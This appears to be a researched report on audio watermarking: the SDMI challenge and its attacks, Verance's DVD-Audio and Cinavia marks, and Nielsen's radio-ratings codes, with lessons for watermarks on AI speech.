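The challenge ran from 15 September to 8 October 2000 and covered six technologies, labelled A to F, of which four (A, B, C and F) were watermarks. For each watermark, SDMI supplied three two-minute clips at CD quality: an unmarked song, the same song with the mark, and a different song with the mark. Entrants had to make the mark in the third clip undetectable without spoiling the sound. They received no documentation, embedder or detector, and could only submit their attempts to an online oracle, which showed whether each had succeeded.

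Technologies D and E were meant to stop people from making their own CDs out of tracks from different sources. The oracle for D returned "invalid" even for SDMI's own correct examples, and SDMI never repaired it. The researchers studied D as far as they could. SDMI supplied no music for E, and the researchers did not study it.

SDMI offered $10,000 for each technology, split among everyone who broke it. Winners had to hand over their rights in the attack and keep its details secret. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and the rest of the team gave up the money so they could publish. In *Declaration of Edward Felten* (2001), a sworn statement for a later lawsuit, Felten explains that the rules also forbade any use of the clips after the contest. The team therefore could not run the small follow-up experiments researchers usually do while writing a paper.

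Entrants could get their clips judged only by the oracle, so the team tested it too. It rejected clips with perfect sound and an intact mark, and also clips with poor sound and no mark. An accepted clip had therefore passed both a mark detector and some check of sound quality. Matthew Oppenheim of SDMI later confirmed to Felten by telephone that acceptance meant the detector had found no mark.

### How the four marks failed

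The oracle accepted the team's attacks on all four watermarks. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, describes a different weakness in almost every one.

Watermark A added short, rapidly changing echoes, which the researchers found by comparing marked and unmarked copies of the same song. B left narrow gaps in the spectrum. C put its energy into short bursts within a single narrow band, so its detector depended on a small part of the sound. F did not survive slight changes in timing, a method the team had first tried while studying A.

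A patent helped the researchers identify A. Once they suspected a complicated form of echo hiding, they knew which terms to search for, and they found an Aris patent that listed a similar scheme as one of its variants. They had already worked out most of what they read there, but the patent confirmed that they were looking for the right kind of scheme, indicated that Verance was probably the maker, and suggested that the echoes switched between a fixed set of delays instead of varying smoothly. That last detail helped them find how the pattern repeated.

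This is good evidence that the marks could be removed, but it doesn't show how reliably. Each watermark had only one target clip, and the team's paper gives no success rate over a range of music. SDMI also did not publish its detectors' thresholds or false-positive rates, so nobody outside SDMI could tell how far each mark had fallen below the detection threshold.

### SDMI's count

SDMI judged entries in two stages, according to The Register's *How the hack SDMI challenge was run*. Automatic detectors rejected any clip in which they found traces of a mark. Expert listeners, known as "golden ears", then decided whether the remaining clips sounded good enough. SDMI also wanted an attack to work on other songs and to come with technical documentation.

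By November only three watermarks remained. The Register reported that SDMI had eliminated the fourth because listeners could hear it too easily, while Chiariglione told reporters that a vendor had withdrawn its technology. Salon's *SDMI* (2000), drawing on the testing committee's documents, reported that attacks on all three had passed the oracle, but two of the watermarks survived the later tests. The attack on Verance's mark failed the listening test by a vote of 2 to 1. The attack on a mark from another company, Blue Spike, apparently worked on at least one of three further songs, but failed because it did not work on all three.

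Neither result is strong evidence of security. If the 2-to-1 vote came from three listeners, listeners choosing at random would have produced a majority against the attacked clips half the time. An attack that works on one song in three would still be a serious problem for a system meant to protect a whole catalogue.

It was unclear how good an attacked clip had to sound. A source quoted in The Register's *SDMI hack* (2000) said that attacked clips had already passed a preliminary test for sounding better than an MP3 file at 64 kilobits per second. Yet SDMI told entrants in its rejection notices that an attack must not adversely affect the music, which could mean a much higher standard. People who were already swapping MP3 files had accepted some loss of quality, so the lower standard seems closer to what a pirate would need. Attackers of marks on AI speech may need even less, since a fraudulent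 telephone call doesn't require CD-quality sound.

SDMI's dispute with the Princeton team was partly about who counted as an entrant. BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000) quotes Chiariglione as saying that no attack had succeeded against three of the six technologies. The team replied that SDMI no longer considered them contestants because they had given up the prize, and that this did not affect whether their attacks worked. Salon could not establish whether SDMI had included the team's submissions in the later tests.

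Craver and colleagues say that both of their attacks on C passed the golden-ear test after the contest. They do not claim this for A, B or F, and they acknowledge a continuing debate about whether their attacks damaged the sound too much. They were confident that with enough marked music to practise on, they could reduce the damage to no more than the watermarks themselves caused, but they never had the chance to show it.

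It was also never settled whether the attacks would work on other songs. SDMI invited the team to a second round with new clips but no oracle and no unmarked music. The Register's *Uni team claims SDMI cracked, and 'inherently vulnerable'* quotes the researchers' objection that this gave them much less information than the first round had, so a failure would not have shown that their first success was a fluke. On 23 October, Felten offered to attack more clips under the original conditions, and Oppenheim declined for SDMI. The missing evidence therefore counts less against the team than if its members had refused all further tests.

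### How the contest differed from piracy

In several ways the contest was harder than real piracy. A pirate would have had more than three weeks and would not have stopped when the licence on the clips ran out. Anyone who bought an SDMI player could have taken it apart to learn how it detected the mark, or used it as an oracle that gave results faster than SDMI's website. The web oracle also did not show whether a rejected clip had failed because of its mark or its sound, according to the researchers' list of questions and answers, which Horns (2000) reposted with their *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*.

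The contest also left out attacks on the fragile mark. Craver and colleagues suspected that A combined a robust mark with a fragile one, and that the higher-pitched echoes were the fragile part. If so, a pirate could have left the robust mark in place and repaired the fragile one, but the oracle would have rejected the result because it still contained a detectable mark.

In other ways the contest was easier. SDMI gave every entrant an exact pair of clips, with and without the mark. Freedom to Tinker's *How Watermarks Fail* (2006), a blog post by a member of the team, calls attacks that use such a pair "Rosetta Stone" attacks. Comparing the clips shows where the mark is, which is usually enough to remove it from other files. A pirate with only marked releases would need another method. SDMI also asked entrants to defeat only one clip per watermark, while a useful piracy tool would have to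 work on almost any song without an expert adjusting it each time.

In practice, if one skilled person builds a tool and shares it, other people can remove marks without understanding them. The team's time in the contest is therefore some guide to how much effort the first attack on a secret design takes, but a poor guide to the effort of later attacks that use a shared tool.

### The weaknesses that researchers already knew

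SDMI had less excuse for the failure of F, because timing attacks on watermarks were already public. *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1998) had shown that changes too slight for people to notice could defeat most of the marking schemes then in the literature. For sound, tiny timing changes throughout a recording were enough to misalign simple spread-spectrum detectors.

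Echo hiding was one of the few methods to withstand that attack, since small timing errors leave an echo in place. Petitcolas and colleagues therefore needed a separate attack. After several failed attempts, they found one that estimated the echo from the marked recording alone and then cancelled it. The echoes in SDMI's watermark A changed rapidly, which would have made this estimation harder, but the contest's matched clips gave the Princeton team an easier way to see them.

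The 1998 paper also explains why a better design might not have rescued SDMI. In 1997 the record industry's international federation, IFPI, had asked for a mark that would carry 20 bits per second and survive compression, added noise, speed changes of 10% and two conversions to analogue sound and back. It also wanted the mark to be impossible to remove by any other means without ruining the music. Petitcolas and colleagues concluded that any system attempting all of this would fail, because a mark robust enough would carry far too few bits. Kirovski and Malvar's later system, which carried at most one bit per second, is consistent with that view.

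The researchers did not conclude that watermarking was useless. A company that checks which recordings a radio station has played, for instance, may only need a mark that survives ordinary interference. But they expected trouble wherever the public could check for a mark, because an attacker can keep altering a file until the detector stops finding it. Unless someone made a breakthrough, they wrote, such systems would have to rely on tamper-resistant hardware or a central service for reading marks. SDMI planned to put detectors in players. Google and ElevenLabs run central services, which at least hide the detector's workings from users.

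The 1998 attacks and the SDMI contest provide fairly independent evidence. The 1998 researchers chose schemes they could examine, while those in the contest attacked undocumented schemes that an industry group had shortlisted. Both groups found that small changes to the audio were enough to defeat the watermarks. Neither tested a neural watermark, whose designers can include timing changes in training, so these results are a better guide to where neural watermarks may be weak than to how often they will fail.

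### The legal threat and the end of SDMI

The team submitted its paper to the Fourth International Information Hiding Workshop, to be held in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April, Oppenheim, SDMI's secretary, wrote to Felten on the letterhead of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). In the letter, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, Oppenheim (2001) urged the researchers to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. He argued that the contest's terms had allowed them to attack the clips but not to publish what they learned, and that publication could expose them to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that restricts tools and information for getting around copy protection.

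Oppenheim also argued that publication might help people remove Verance's watermark, which was already in use on DVD-Audio discs and in SDMI's first-phase products. This is a more serious argument than the one about the contest's terms, because a company cannot recall and re-mark every disc it has sold.

On 26 April Felten (2001) told the workshop that the team would not present its paper because of the threat of a lawsuit. The withdrawal could do little to keep the methods secret, because a web page dated 20 April, *RIAA Challenges SDMI Attack*, had already reproduced the draft along with Oppenheim's letter.

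*An Analysis of One of the SDMI Candidates* (Boeuf and Stern, 2001), in the same workshop's proceedings, examines one SDMI watermark in detail and explains how to defeat it. This separate attack makes it harder to attribute the contest's outcome to one unusually skilled team, though it covers only one of the four marks.

In June the researchers, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for a ruling that they had a right to publish. Later that month RIAA (2001) told the court that neither it nor SDMI would sue over the papers. Craver and colleagues presented their work at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington that August. The judge dismissed the case in November, and EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) announced that the team would not appeal. The announcement cited assurances from the government and the industry,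 including an RIAA statement that it had felt "Felten should publish his findings", which is hard to reconcile with Oppenheim's request to destroy the paper.

SDMI had stopped work on Phase II by then. After a meeting in Amsterdam in May 2001, it announced that its members could not agree on any combination of the proposed technologies. Its spokesman, Paul Jessop, told TWICE, a consumer-electronics trade magazine, that a decision required near-unanimity and no combination met everyone's needs. SDMI planned to meet in September to reconsider its future, but TWICE's *SDMI Indefinitely Postpones A Reevaluation Of Its Future* reported that members had called off the meeting without setting another date.

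The attacks were probably only part of the reason. SDMI's statement, quoted in The Register's *Dead in the watermark, SDMI turns to chips, players?*, listed resistance to attack alongside performance, efficiency and audio quality. Chiariglione, who had left by then, later gave a different explanation, that golden-ear listeners could notice every proposed technology. Stereophile's *Last night I saw him on the stair* describes some of those listening tests. One recording engineer scored 8 out of 8 on the first, 3 on the second and 1 on the third. Guessing would give a perfect score once in 256 attempts on average.

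SDMI's first-phase watermark remained in use after the group's search for a second watermark ended. Stereophile's *Verance Reconfirmed as SDMI Standard* reported that more than 40 companies had licensed Verance's technology, which continued to control copying on DVD-Audio discs.

### Would publishing the designs have helped?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, because a key is far easier to change than a whole system. Petitcolas and colleagues applied this principle to hidden marks. Craver and colleagues raised it again after finding the Aris patent, since a company that has patented its method can't expect it to stay secret.

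The contest supports the principle as a warning against secrecy. The oracle accepted an attack on A before the researchers understood how A worked, and they noted that the attack had required little information about the scheme. A published design would have saved them some time, but they did not need one to remove the mark.

Publishing a full description might have done more harm to the fragile mark, because it would have made that mark easier to restore. Restoring a mark requires knowing what the detector expects, while removing one only requires damaging it. Secrecy therefore helped more against forgery than against removal, although a pirate could probably have recovered the same information by taking a player apart.

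Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes that there is a key to keep secret. According to the researchers, SDMI's watermarks could be detected without a secret key, and every player would have contained the information needed to locate them. Scott Moskowitz, the founder of Blue Spike, told Salon that a workable system would need a secret key, an approach that SDMI had decided not to examine. His company sold watermarking technology, so he was not a neutral judge. Even with a secret key, every player would have contained it, and a determined owner might have extracted it.

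A key protects a watermark less than it protects an encrypted message, because a pirate only needs to scramble the watermark, while scrambling an encrypted message doesn't help a spy read it. The timing attacks of 1998 worked against spread-spectrum marks without revealing their keys. A key can still stop outsiders from reading or copying a mark, and it can force them to alter more of the recording because they don't know where the mark is.

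Publication would have helped SDMI most before it chose a technology. Outside researchers could have pointed out the narrow bands and the sensitivity to timing while the design was still easy to change. They might also have persuaded SDMI to give up the plan sooner, since the Princeton team thought that any system with a detector in the pirate's own player would remain vulnerable. Verance's mark was already on discs, so publication created immediate risks for the company, which had few ways to use the lessons.

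Secrecy works better when the public has no detector. According to Freedom to Tinker, a watermark is strongest when every listener gets the same marked version and only the watermark's owner can look for it, as when a company monitors broadcasts. The method itself doesn't have to be secret if detection requires a key.

Given SDMI's experience, Google has little reason to rely on a secret design to protect SynthID's audio mark. The comparison is not exact, because SDMI gave its attackers the same song with and without the mark, while a customer who generates speech normally receives only the marked clip.

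## Watermarks enforced by disc players

Verance's music watermark stayed in use on DVD-Audio discs after the SDMI contest, and the company later developed another mark, Cinavia, for film soundtracks. Both relied on disc players to look for the mark and act on it. Their history shows that a mark can resist removal for a long time, but that this may matter little when a copy will play on a machine that doesn't check for the mark.

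### From DVD-Audio to Blu-ray

Verance says its mark was chosen as a music standard in July 1999, three months earlier than The Register reported. The companies designing copy protection for DVD-Audio also chose the mark. According to TWICE, it would carry copying rules, and its use on discs would be optional. In October 2000, just after the contest, Stereophile's *Claims and Counterclaims in SDMI Hack Challenge* described Warner's marked discs as still to come. Marked discs were on sale by the following April, when Oppenheim wrote that DVD-Audio was using the mark. From June 2001, every new model of DVD-Audio player had to detect it.

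DVD-Audio discs also had encryption, which people later bypassed using a software player. Audioholics reported that the watermark survived in the copied music. But anyone could play the copies as ordinary sound files on a computer with no detector. In July 2009 a programmer published a detailed analysis of the mark and a free program that found and neutralised it.

By then Verance had moved on to films. The major studios adopted Cinavia in January 2007. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks* describes how sound engineers add the watermark during post-production. Widescreen Review (2007) reported that in July 2007 Verance began licensing the detector to makers of high-definition disc players.

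Players with a detector began to appear in March 2009. That June, the final licence terms for AACS, the encryption system on Blu-ray discs, made detection mandatory from a later date. A contract clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Secure Video Paths Sample Clauses* gives that date as 1 February 2012.

### How a player enforces the mark

Manufacturers need decryption keys to build players for commercial Blu-ray discs, and they can get these keys only from AACS LA, which licenses the encryption system. AACS LA can therefore make them include a watermark detector that does nothing for their customers. The *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), whose watermark rules date from November 2012, sets out what the player must do.

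Studios can use two marks. "Trusted Source" is for films sold to the public, and "No Home Use" is for soundtracks that should never be played at home, such as those of cinema prints and airline copies.

When playing an original disc, the player finds the AACS encryption that belongs with the film and doesn't look for the Trusted Source mark. A copy usually lacks that encryption, so the player checks the sound. For a film of an hour or more, it must find the mark in at least seven of nine successive 200-second stretches before muting the sound. It then has one second to do so, keeps the sound muted for at least 15 seconds, disables the "unmute" button and displays a message. If the player detects the mark again during that time, the sound stays muted for longer.

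The player responds more harshly to a No Home Use mark. It stops the film, whether or not the disc is encrypted, and the viewer has to start again from the beginning. If the machine is copying a film with either mark, it stops copying. The player may not tell the viewer in any of these cases that Verance, AACS or the studios are responsible.

The rules also require manufacturers to make the detector difficult to bypass with common tools, such as screwdrivers, or specialised ones, such as debuggers. The standard for common tools is that a typical consumer should not be able to defeat the detector without risking serious damage to the player. AACS LA set a higher standard for the decryption functions, which also had to resist professional equipment.

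Ganesh T S (2012) tested this on a PlayStation 3 in *Cinavia DRM*, an article for the technology site AnandTech. A copy of *Battlefield LA* played for more than 20 minutes before the sound went off. This fits the rule, since the seventh stretch of 200 seconds begins after 20 minutes. A copy of *The Losers* went silent within a minute, which is harder to explain with the rule. The detector may have carried over its count from an earlier film. Cinavia's *How can I use professional content in my own home movies* suggests that this can happen, since it advises playing ten minutes of another disc between recordings that contain film clips.

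### What a low message rate buys

The DVD-Audio mark and Cinavia carry about 3 bits in every 15 seconds, or 0.2 bits per second. Three bits distinguish only eight messages, which is enough for a copying rule but far too few to identify a film.

In return, each bit gets a great deal of sound. At 48,000 samples per second, a common rate for film soundtracks, each bit can draw on 240,000 samples. WavMark's 32 bits per second leave each bit 500 samples of speech. In the correlation detector described earlier, with a mark 30 decibels below a host that behaves like noise, 240,000 samples give each bit a margin of 15.5 standard deviations. With 500 samples the margin is 0.7, and the detector would misread almost one bit in four. (WavMark's trained decoder does much better than that, but it has no more sound to work with.)

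The slow mark's larger margin helps it survive damage. If a poor recording kept only a quarter of the mark's amplitude, the margin would still be 3.9 standard deviations, and the detector would misread about one bit in 18,000. Real soundtracks don't behave as simply as noise, and Verance has not published full details of its detector, so these figures show the size of the advantage rather than Cinavia's actual error rate.

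Repetition helps too, because a 200-second stretch has room for 13 complete marks. Suppose that damage makes four out of five marks unreadable at random, and that one readable mark per stretch is enough. The player would still find the mark in about 94% of stretches, and in at least seven out of nine stretches about 99% of the time. Requiring seven out of nine also makes false alarms very rare. If each unmarked stretch had an independent 1% chance of setting off the detector, at least seven out of nine would do so in about one of every 3 trillion sets of nine.

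Verance designed Cinavia to survive compression, changes of speed and recording through a microphone. AnandTech played a five-minute clip of *The Wolfman* on a PlayStation, which stopped it within seconds. Someone had filmed the clip in a cinema, and its sound was so noisy that it had probably come through a microphone. The test shows that the mark could survive the kind of copying the studios most wanted to stop, though one clip can't establish a detection rate.

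Designers of speech watermarks can rarely accept such a low rate. A five-second voice message would hold one bit, and a 16-bit payload would take 80 seconds. Cinavia's resistance to damage is therefore a poor guide to what a mark on short speech clips can achieve.

### Players without a detector

Many players had no detector. CDRinfo's *Audio Watermark Licensing Started For Blu-Ray and HD DVD* noted that players built under the interim AACS licence did not detect the mark. Computers and cheap media players outside the AACS system were never required to detect it, and even licensed players had to check for it only in content read from an optical drive.

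The 2012 deadline did not close this gap at once. AnandTech understood it to cover only players that manufacturers submitted for certification after 1 February, so older models could stay on sale. The rules as revised that November refer instead to players produced on or after a set date. Philips (2017) confirmed that it had put the detector in all its Blu-ray players shipped from February 2012 and offered it to owners of older ones as a software update. But AnandTech's industry sources expected certification tests not to check for Cinavia for another 8 to 12 months, and some players to pass without it.

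Contracts extended the requirement slightly. One clause, collected by Law Insider, obliged a video service to require detectors in certain new devices that could play both its films and Blu-ray discs. According to Verance, the PlayStation 4 and Xbox One began to include Cinavia in August 2013. Neither step affected media players that couldn't read Blu-ray discs.

For AI speech, the closest equivalents are a phone or website that never checks for a mark and a generator that never adds one.

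### Flaws in players that had a detector

The next attacks were on the players. In September 2012 a forum post by Big Vern (2012), *Cinavia protection on Blu-Ray discs finally broken?*, relayed a report about Pixbytes, the developer of the disc-copying program DVD-Ranger. Pixbytes said it had accidentally found a way to bypass the protection without removing the mark, while working on other software. From January 2013 other companies also sold software that exploited bugs and loopholes in players.

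Such a failure is weak evidence about the watermark itself, which is still in the soundtrack and would still trigger a working detector. A manufacturer can often fix the flaw with an update, but the fix may take a long time. The AACS rules gave a manufacturer that learned of a new weakness up to 18 months to stop distributing the affected product.

### Removing the mark from the soundtrack

In August 2013 the DVD-Ranger developers published a paper on removing Cinavia itself. Their trial software located the marked parts of the soundtrack and cut them out, which could leave audible gaps. An outside tester reported that a trial version defeated the protection, which makes this the earliest removal claim with some independent support. It was only a partial success, because removal is usually expected to preserve sound quality too.

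In May 2014, the developers made a bolder claim, advertising a paid product that would remove the mark without audible loss. TechSpot treated Cinavia as cracked but described no test of its own. Digital Digest's *Cinavia Anti-Piracy Protection Cracked?* (2014) reported only that the protection might have been broken.

Users soon suspected that the product did not remove the watermark. In the VideoHelp forum thread *'Unbeatable' Cinavia Anti-Piracy Technology Cracked by DVD-Ranger*, one member explained the suspicion that the company was taking lower-quality, unmarked soundtracks from DVDs and distributing them inside the product's "database" files. Forum members had already extracted complete audio tracks from those files, including one for the film *Elysium* that sounded dull to the member who extracted it.

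A copy that plays without interruption doesn't prove that the mark was removed, because replacing the soundtrack would have the same result. The extracted tracks are better evidence, and they point to replacement. The developers might have removed the mark from the replacement soundtracks before distributing them, but nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed that. If they only swapped the audio, this counts in Cinavia's favour, because a company with a strong commercial reason to remove the mark found it easier to supply a whole new soundtrack.

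People first got around Cinavia by using players without detectors, then by exploiting flaws in players that had them, and finally by removing the mark. The DVD-Audio mark is a partial exception to this order, because researchers attacked the signal itself in 2000, before most DVD-Audio players existed.

### How long the marks lasted

The answer depends on what counts as a break and when the clock starts.

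| Mark | In use from | Event | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD-Audio mark | August 2000 (first portable player to use it) | October 2000: contest attack passes SDMI's automatic checks | About 2 months |
| DVD-Audio mark | April 2001 at the latest (marked discs on sale) | July 2009: public analysis and free neutraliser | At least 8 years 3 months |
| Cinavia | March 2009 (disc players with a detector) | September 2012: claim to bypass players without removing the mark | 3 years 6 months |
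| Cinavia | March 2009 | August 2013: published removal method that harms the sound | 4 years 5 months |
| Cinavia | March 2009 | May 2014: disputed claim of unnoticeable removal | 5 years 2 months |

The most reasonable figure for Cinavia is 4 years and 5 months. It would be more than two years longer if counted from January 2007, when Cinavia was adopted for films, but almost nobody had a player to test an attack on then. It would be only 18 months if counted from February 2012, when detection became compulsory.

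The DVD-Audio mark lasted two months if the contest attack counts as breaking it, and more than eight years if only the 2009 program counts. The contest attack was credible evidence that the mark was weak, although Verance disputed it and SDMI's listeners narrowly rejected the sound. Unlike the 2009 program, it did not give the public a tool. The long gap may be due more to lack of interest than to the strength of the mark. By Verance's own account, record companies had released only hundreds of high-resolution titles by March 2005, so few people had much reason to work on breaking it. People who clone voices for fraud have a stronger motive, and some marks on AI speech already have public detectors on which to test an attack. Eight years would therefore be a very optimistic forecast for how long marks on AI speech will last.

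Knowing how the DVD-Audio mark worked does not seem to have helped much against Cinavia. The public analysis of the DVD-Audio mark appeared a month after the final AACS terms, but nobody published a method for removing Cinavia until four years later.

### Whether Cinavia succeeded

If Verance's aim was to make copied discs annoying to watch on ordinary players, Cinavia succeeded. It resisted removal for years, even though software companies had customers willing to pay for a solution, and TechSpot called it "particularly difficult to crack". It also caused trouble for people who copied films, and PlayStation 3 owners complained enough that websites devoted to avoiding it appeared.

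Ganesh T S replied that this hardly mattered. By 2012, he argued, people who pirated films mostly downloaded files and played them on a computer or a $40 media player, neither of which had a detector. The only pirated copies that Cinavia reliably spoiled were counterfeit discs, and a person who put one in a licensed player had probably bought it believing it was genuine. He had followed the Blu-ray industry from its start and had never heard anyone call counterfeit Blu-ray discs a problem.

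Cinavia also interrupted playback for people who weren't pirates. Someone who bought a film and made an unencrypted backup would lose the sound, and so might a family whose home movie included part of a film. ClearPlay advises owners in that position to pause, wait 30 seconds and then skip the scene or play a different disc for at least ten minutes. These are not technically false alarms, because the mark is present, but the detector cannot determine why it is there.

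Verance says Cinavia dramatically reduced piracy and increased the studios' revenue, but gives no figures. Ganesh T S had no measurements either, and he was asking the industry to exempt media players that handle personal backups. His argument is still the stronger one, because it depends only on the undisputed fact that many devices did not check for the mark, and even a mark that survives perfectly has no effect on a copy that is never checked.

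The studios and manufacturers paid for this system whether or not it reduced piracy. Ganesh T S reported that manufacturers paid between $10,000 and $300,000 a year, depending on how many players they made, and possibly more for the detector software. Marking cost $50 per soundtrack plus four cents per disc. Marking three soundtracks for a film released on a million discs would have cost $40,150, nearly all of it for the discs.

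Manufacturers accepted these terms because they needed the AACS keys. Verance has offered watermarks for generative AI since August 2023, but phone makers and social networks don't need a key to play synthetic speech. They will check for marks only if a law requires it or they see some benefit.

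## Watermarks that measure radio audiences

Radio stations in large American cities mark their broadcasts willingly, because the marks affect how much they can charge for advertising. Volunteers carry small meters that read the marks, and a ratings company turns the readings into audience figures. The stations and the ratings company both want the marks to survive, so this system has largely avoided the trouble that Verance had with pirates. But it has caused years of argument, mostly about marks that were too faint to read and a machine that made them stronger.

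### How the Portable People Meter works

The ratings company Arbitron developed the Portable People Meter (PPM), which looks like a pager, to replace paper diaries in which listeners wrote down what they had heard. Arbitron had spent more than $100 million on the meter over ten years, according to *Will Arbitron's Personal People Meter Silence Minority Owned Radio Stations?* (2010), the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's transcript of a December 2009 hearing. Nielsen later took over Arbitron and the meter.

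Each station uses an encoder to add tones to its programme that identify the station. The meter picks up these tones from the sound of whatever radio is playing nearby. Nielsen then applies its editing rules and estimates the audience for the whole market. The main American measure is the average quarter-hour audience, the average number of people listening to a station during a 15-minute period.

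Panel members don't have to remember what they heard, but a code in the meter's log proves only that the sound reached the meter. Ed Papazian of Media Dynamics asked, in a comment on MediaPost's *Nielsen Punts On Voltair*, whether the system measures listening at all.

In 2015, stations had about 11,000 Nielsen encoders. Radio World, a trade magazine, reported that Nielsen encouraged every station in a market to use one, even those that did not buy the ratings. A station engineer wrote in the magazine that one meter picking up a station's code could make a big difference to its ratings and income.

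### Why talk registers less well than music

Speech has many gaps in which nothing covers a mark, and this is a problem for the PPM's tones. NAB Pilot, the technology arm of the American broadcasters' association, summarised Barry Blesser's 2015 talk on the problem. Blesser was research director at the Telos Alliance, whose subsidiary 25-Seven Systems sold a device to correct it.

The encoder puts tones in five frequency bands, and the exact frequency of each tone carries the information. It makes a tone only as strong as the programme can hide, and cuts it short when the sound covering it stops. A tone should last about half a second, which is long enough for a detector to distinguish frequencies about 2 hertz apart. In a tenth of a second, it can only distinguish those about 10 hertz apart. Speech consists of short bursts of sound, so the tones hidden in it are often too brief for the meter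 to identify.

The strength of the tones also depends on the type of programme. In *Explaining Voltair Success with the Big Lie(s)*, Blesser (2015) estimated that their energy could vary by as much as 1,000 to 1, because the encoder sets the limit on their strength using only the sound between 1 and 3 kilohertz. A voice that is easy to follow may have little energy in that range.

Blesser imagined a listener walking away from a radio on a beach. The listener might stop hearing the programme at 20 feet, while the meter stops detecting the code at 2 feet. In open air, the power of a sound falls with the square of the distance, so the code would need 100 times more power for the meter to detect it at 20 feet. A 1,000-fold difference in code energy would change the meter's range by a factor of about 32. Blesser's distances were only illustrations. Blesser's employer also benefited from the idea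 that meters missed listeners.

But Nielsen's own tests supported the main point. Inside Radio's *Nielsen To Roll Out Updated PPM Encoders* (2015) reported that with the old encoders, some spoken programmes got credit for as few as 69% of quarter-hours in difficult listening conditions. If a talk station and a music station each had 10,000 listeners, and the meters detected 69% of the talk listeners and all of the music listeners, the talk station would appear to have 41% of the combined audience instead of half. A larger panel would not correct this, because the extra meters would miss speech at the same rate.

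Stations may also change their programmes to suit the meter. Blesser wrote that programmers had shortened or dropped spoken segments and abandoned whole formats. The consultant Richard Harker gave a similar warning, reported by the radio-industry blog Media Confidential (2015). He argued that a format's sound, how loudly people play it and the noise around them all affect its ratings.

Meters may miss even more of the audience for online streams. Radio World's *Is PPM of Any Use for Streaming Media?* cited estimates that nearly 80 million people in PPM markets listened to radio online, while Nielsen's figures showed fewer than half a million. The article suggested that compression might damage the tones, and Blesser reported preliminary laboratory results suggesting that it does. But compression probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because headphones keep sound from reaching the meter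 and the two figures may not count listeners in the same way.

### The complaints of 2009

The best-known complaints about undercounting came from stations with Black and Hispanic audiences. At the December 2009 hearing, Edolphus Towns, the committee's chairman, said ratings of stations owned by or aimed at minorities had fallen by as much as 70% after Arbitron introduced the meter in cities including New York and Philadelphia. Warfield (2009), who ran a company with 17 stations, mostly for African American listeners, testified in *Statement of Charles M. Warfield, Jr* that the stations' ratings had dropped disproportionately.

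Arbitron's chief executive, Michael Skarzynski, replied that the recession and broadcasters' debts were to blame, and that a format aimed at Black adults was the most popular in the 16 largest PPM markets. Darrell Issa, the committee's senior Republican, pointed out that diaries were biased too, because people filling them in from memory might favour stations they felt loyal to. Some of the fall may therefore have come from correcting an earlier overcount.

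The hearing is weak evidence about the watermark, because most of the criticism concerned who carried the meters. According to Adweek's *Arbitron Grilled by House Committee*, Towns gave Arbitron 30 days to produce a plan to address its sample, panel training and lack of accreditation. In a later analysis, the committee concluded that the company recruited too few Hispanics who mainly spoke Spanish, which Arbitron disputed in Next TV's *Arbitron*. A station loses ratings whether its listeners are missing from the panel or their meters miss its codes, so the ratings alone could not show which problem was worse.

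The Media Rating Council, an industry body, audits the system and had accredited the PPM in only two of 33 markets by the time of the hearing. In September 2026 it revoked accreditation in Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Jacksonville (Coats, *Nielsen PPM Accreditation Revoked in Four Major Markets*, 2026), and it refused accreditation in eighteen others (Spot and Web, *Radio USA, MRC revoca l'accreditamento Nielsen PPM in quattro mercati*, 2026). These decisions do not show that the codes failed, because the audits cover everything from recruitment to data processing and the council normally keeps the findings confidential, as its director explained in *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (Ivie, 2009).

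### A broadcaster that stopped marking

On 4 February 2010, Spanish Broadcasting System (SBS) disrupted the ratings simply by no longer encoding its stations in New York, Miami, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Francisco. In an announcement carried by HispanicAd (2010), SBS said it had lost confidence in Arbitron's method, which it believed undercounted minority audiences. MediaPost's *Redial* reported that there was also a payment dispute, in which Arbitron had refused SBS a credit, SBS had stopped paying for the ratings, and Arbitron had stopped delivering them.

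Arbitron obtained a temporary court order requiring nine SBS stations to resume encoding, according to Radio World's *Court Order* (2010). The court reversed the order in late March. Research Live's *Court lifts order forcing SBS to keep encoding in Arbitron PPM dispute* explains that Arbitron had not shown that its ratings business would suffer irreparable harm. The missing codes did harm the ratings, however, and the two companies later settled. HispanicAd's *Arbitron & Spanish Broadcasting System enter Into Settlement Agreement* reported that SBS agreed to encode again in all its PPM markets.

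SBS switched off the embedder, which it controlled, so it had no need to remove marks from the audio. The owner of a speech generator could do the same. Arbitron had a contract to enforce and knew which stations should have carried codes. A platform that receives an unmarked clip from an unknown source has no such contract and does not know whether the clip should have carried a mark.

### Voltair

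In 2014 stations began to install Voltair, a $15,000 processor from 25-Seven. It showed a station how strong its codes were and could strengthen weak ones by an amount the station chose. That summer some stations' ratings jumped by 30% or more, according to MediaPost's *Nielsen Prepares To Address Voltair Radio Ratings* (2015). Nobody outside the company had a full list of users, so it was hard to tell how many of these jumps came from the device.

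Radio World reported that the maker had sold about 650 units by July 2015, which would have brought in nearly $10 million at the list price. Stations had an obvious reason to buy one, especially if a competitor might already have one.

Nielsen tested a Voltair unit and presented its conclusions to clients on 21 July. It said the device interfered with the encoding by "altering Nielsen watermarks and by making them audible", as quoted in Jacobson's *Nielsen Audio Says No To Telos Alliance’s Voltair Processor*. Nielsen accepted that the device helped when background noise was at least as loud as the programme. But it doubted whether people were listening in such conditions, and warned that stations could get credit for sound nobody could understand. It also said the benefit appeared in single-minute measurements but not in the quarter-hour averages that stations used to sell advertising.

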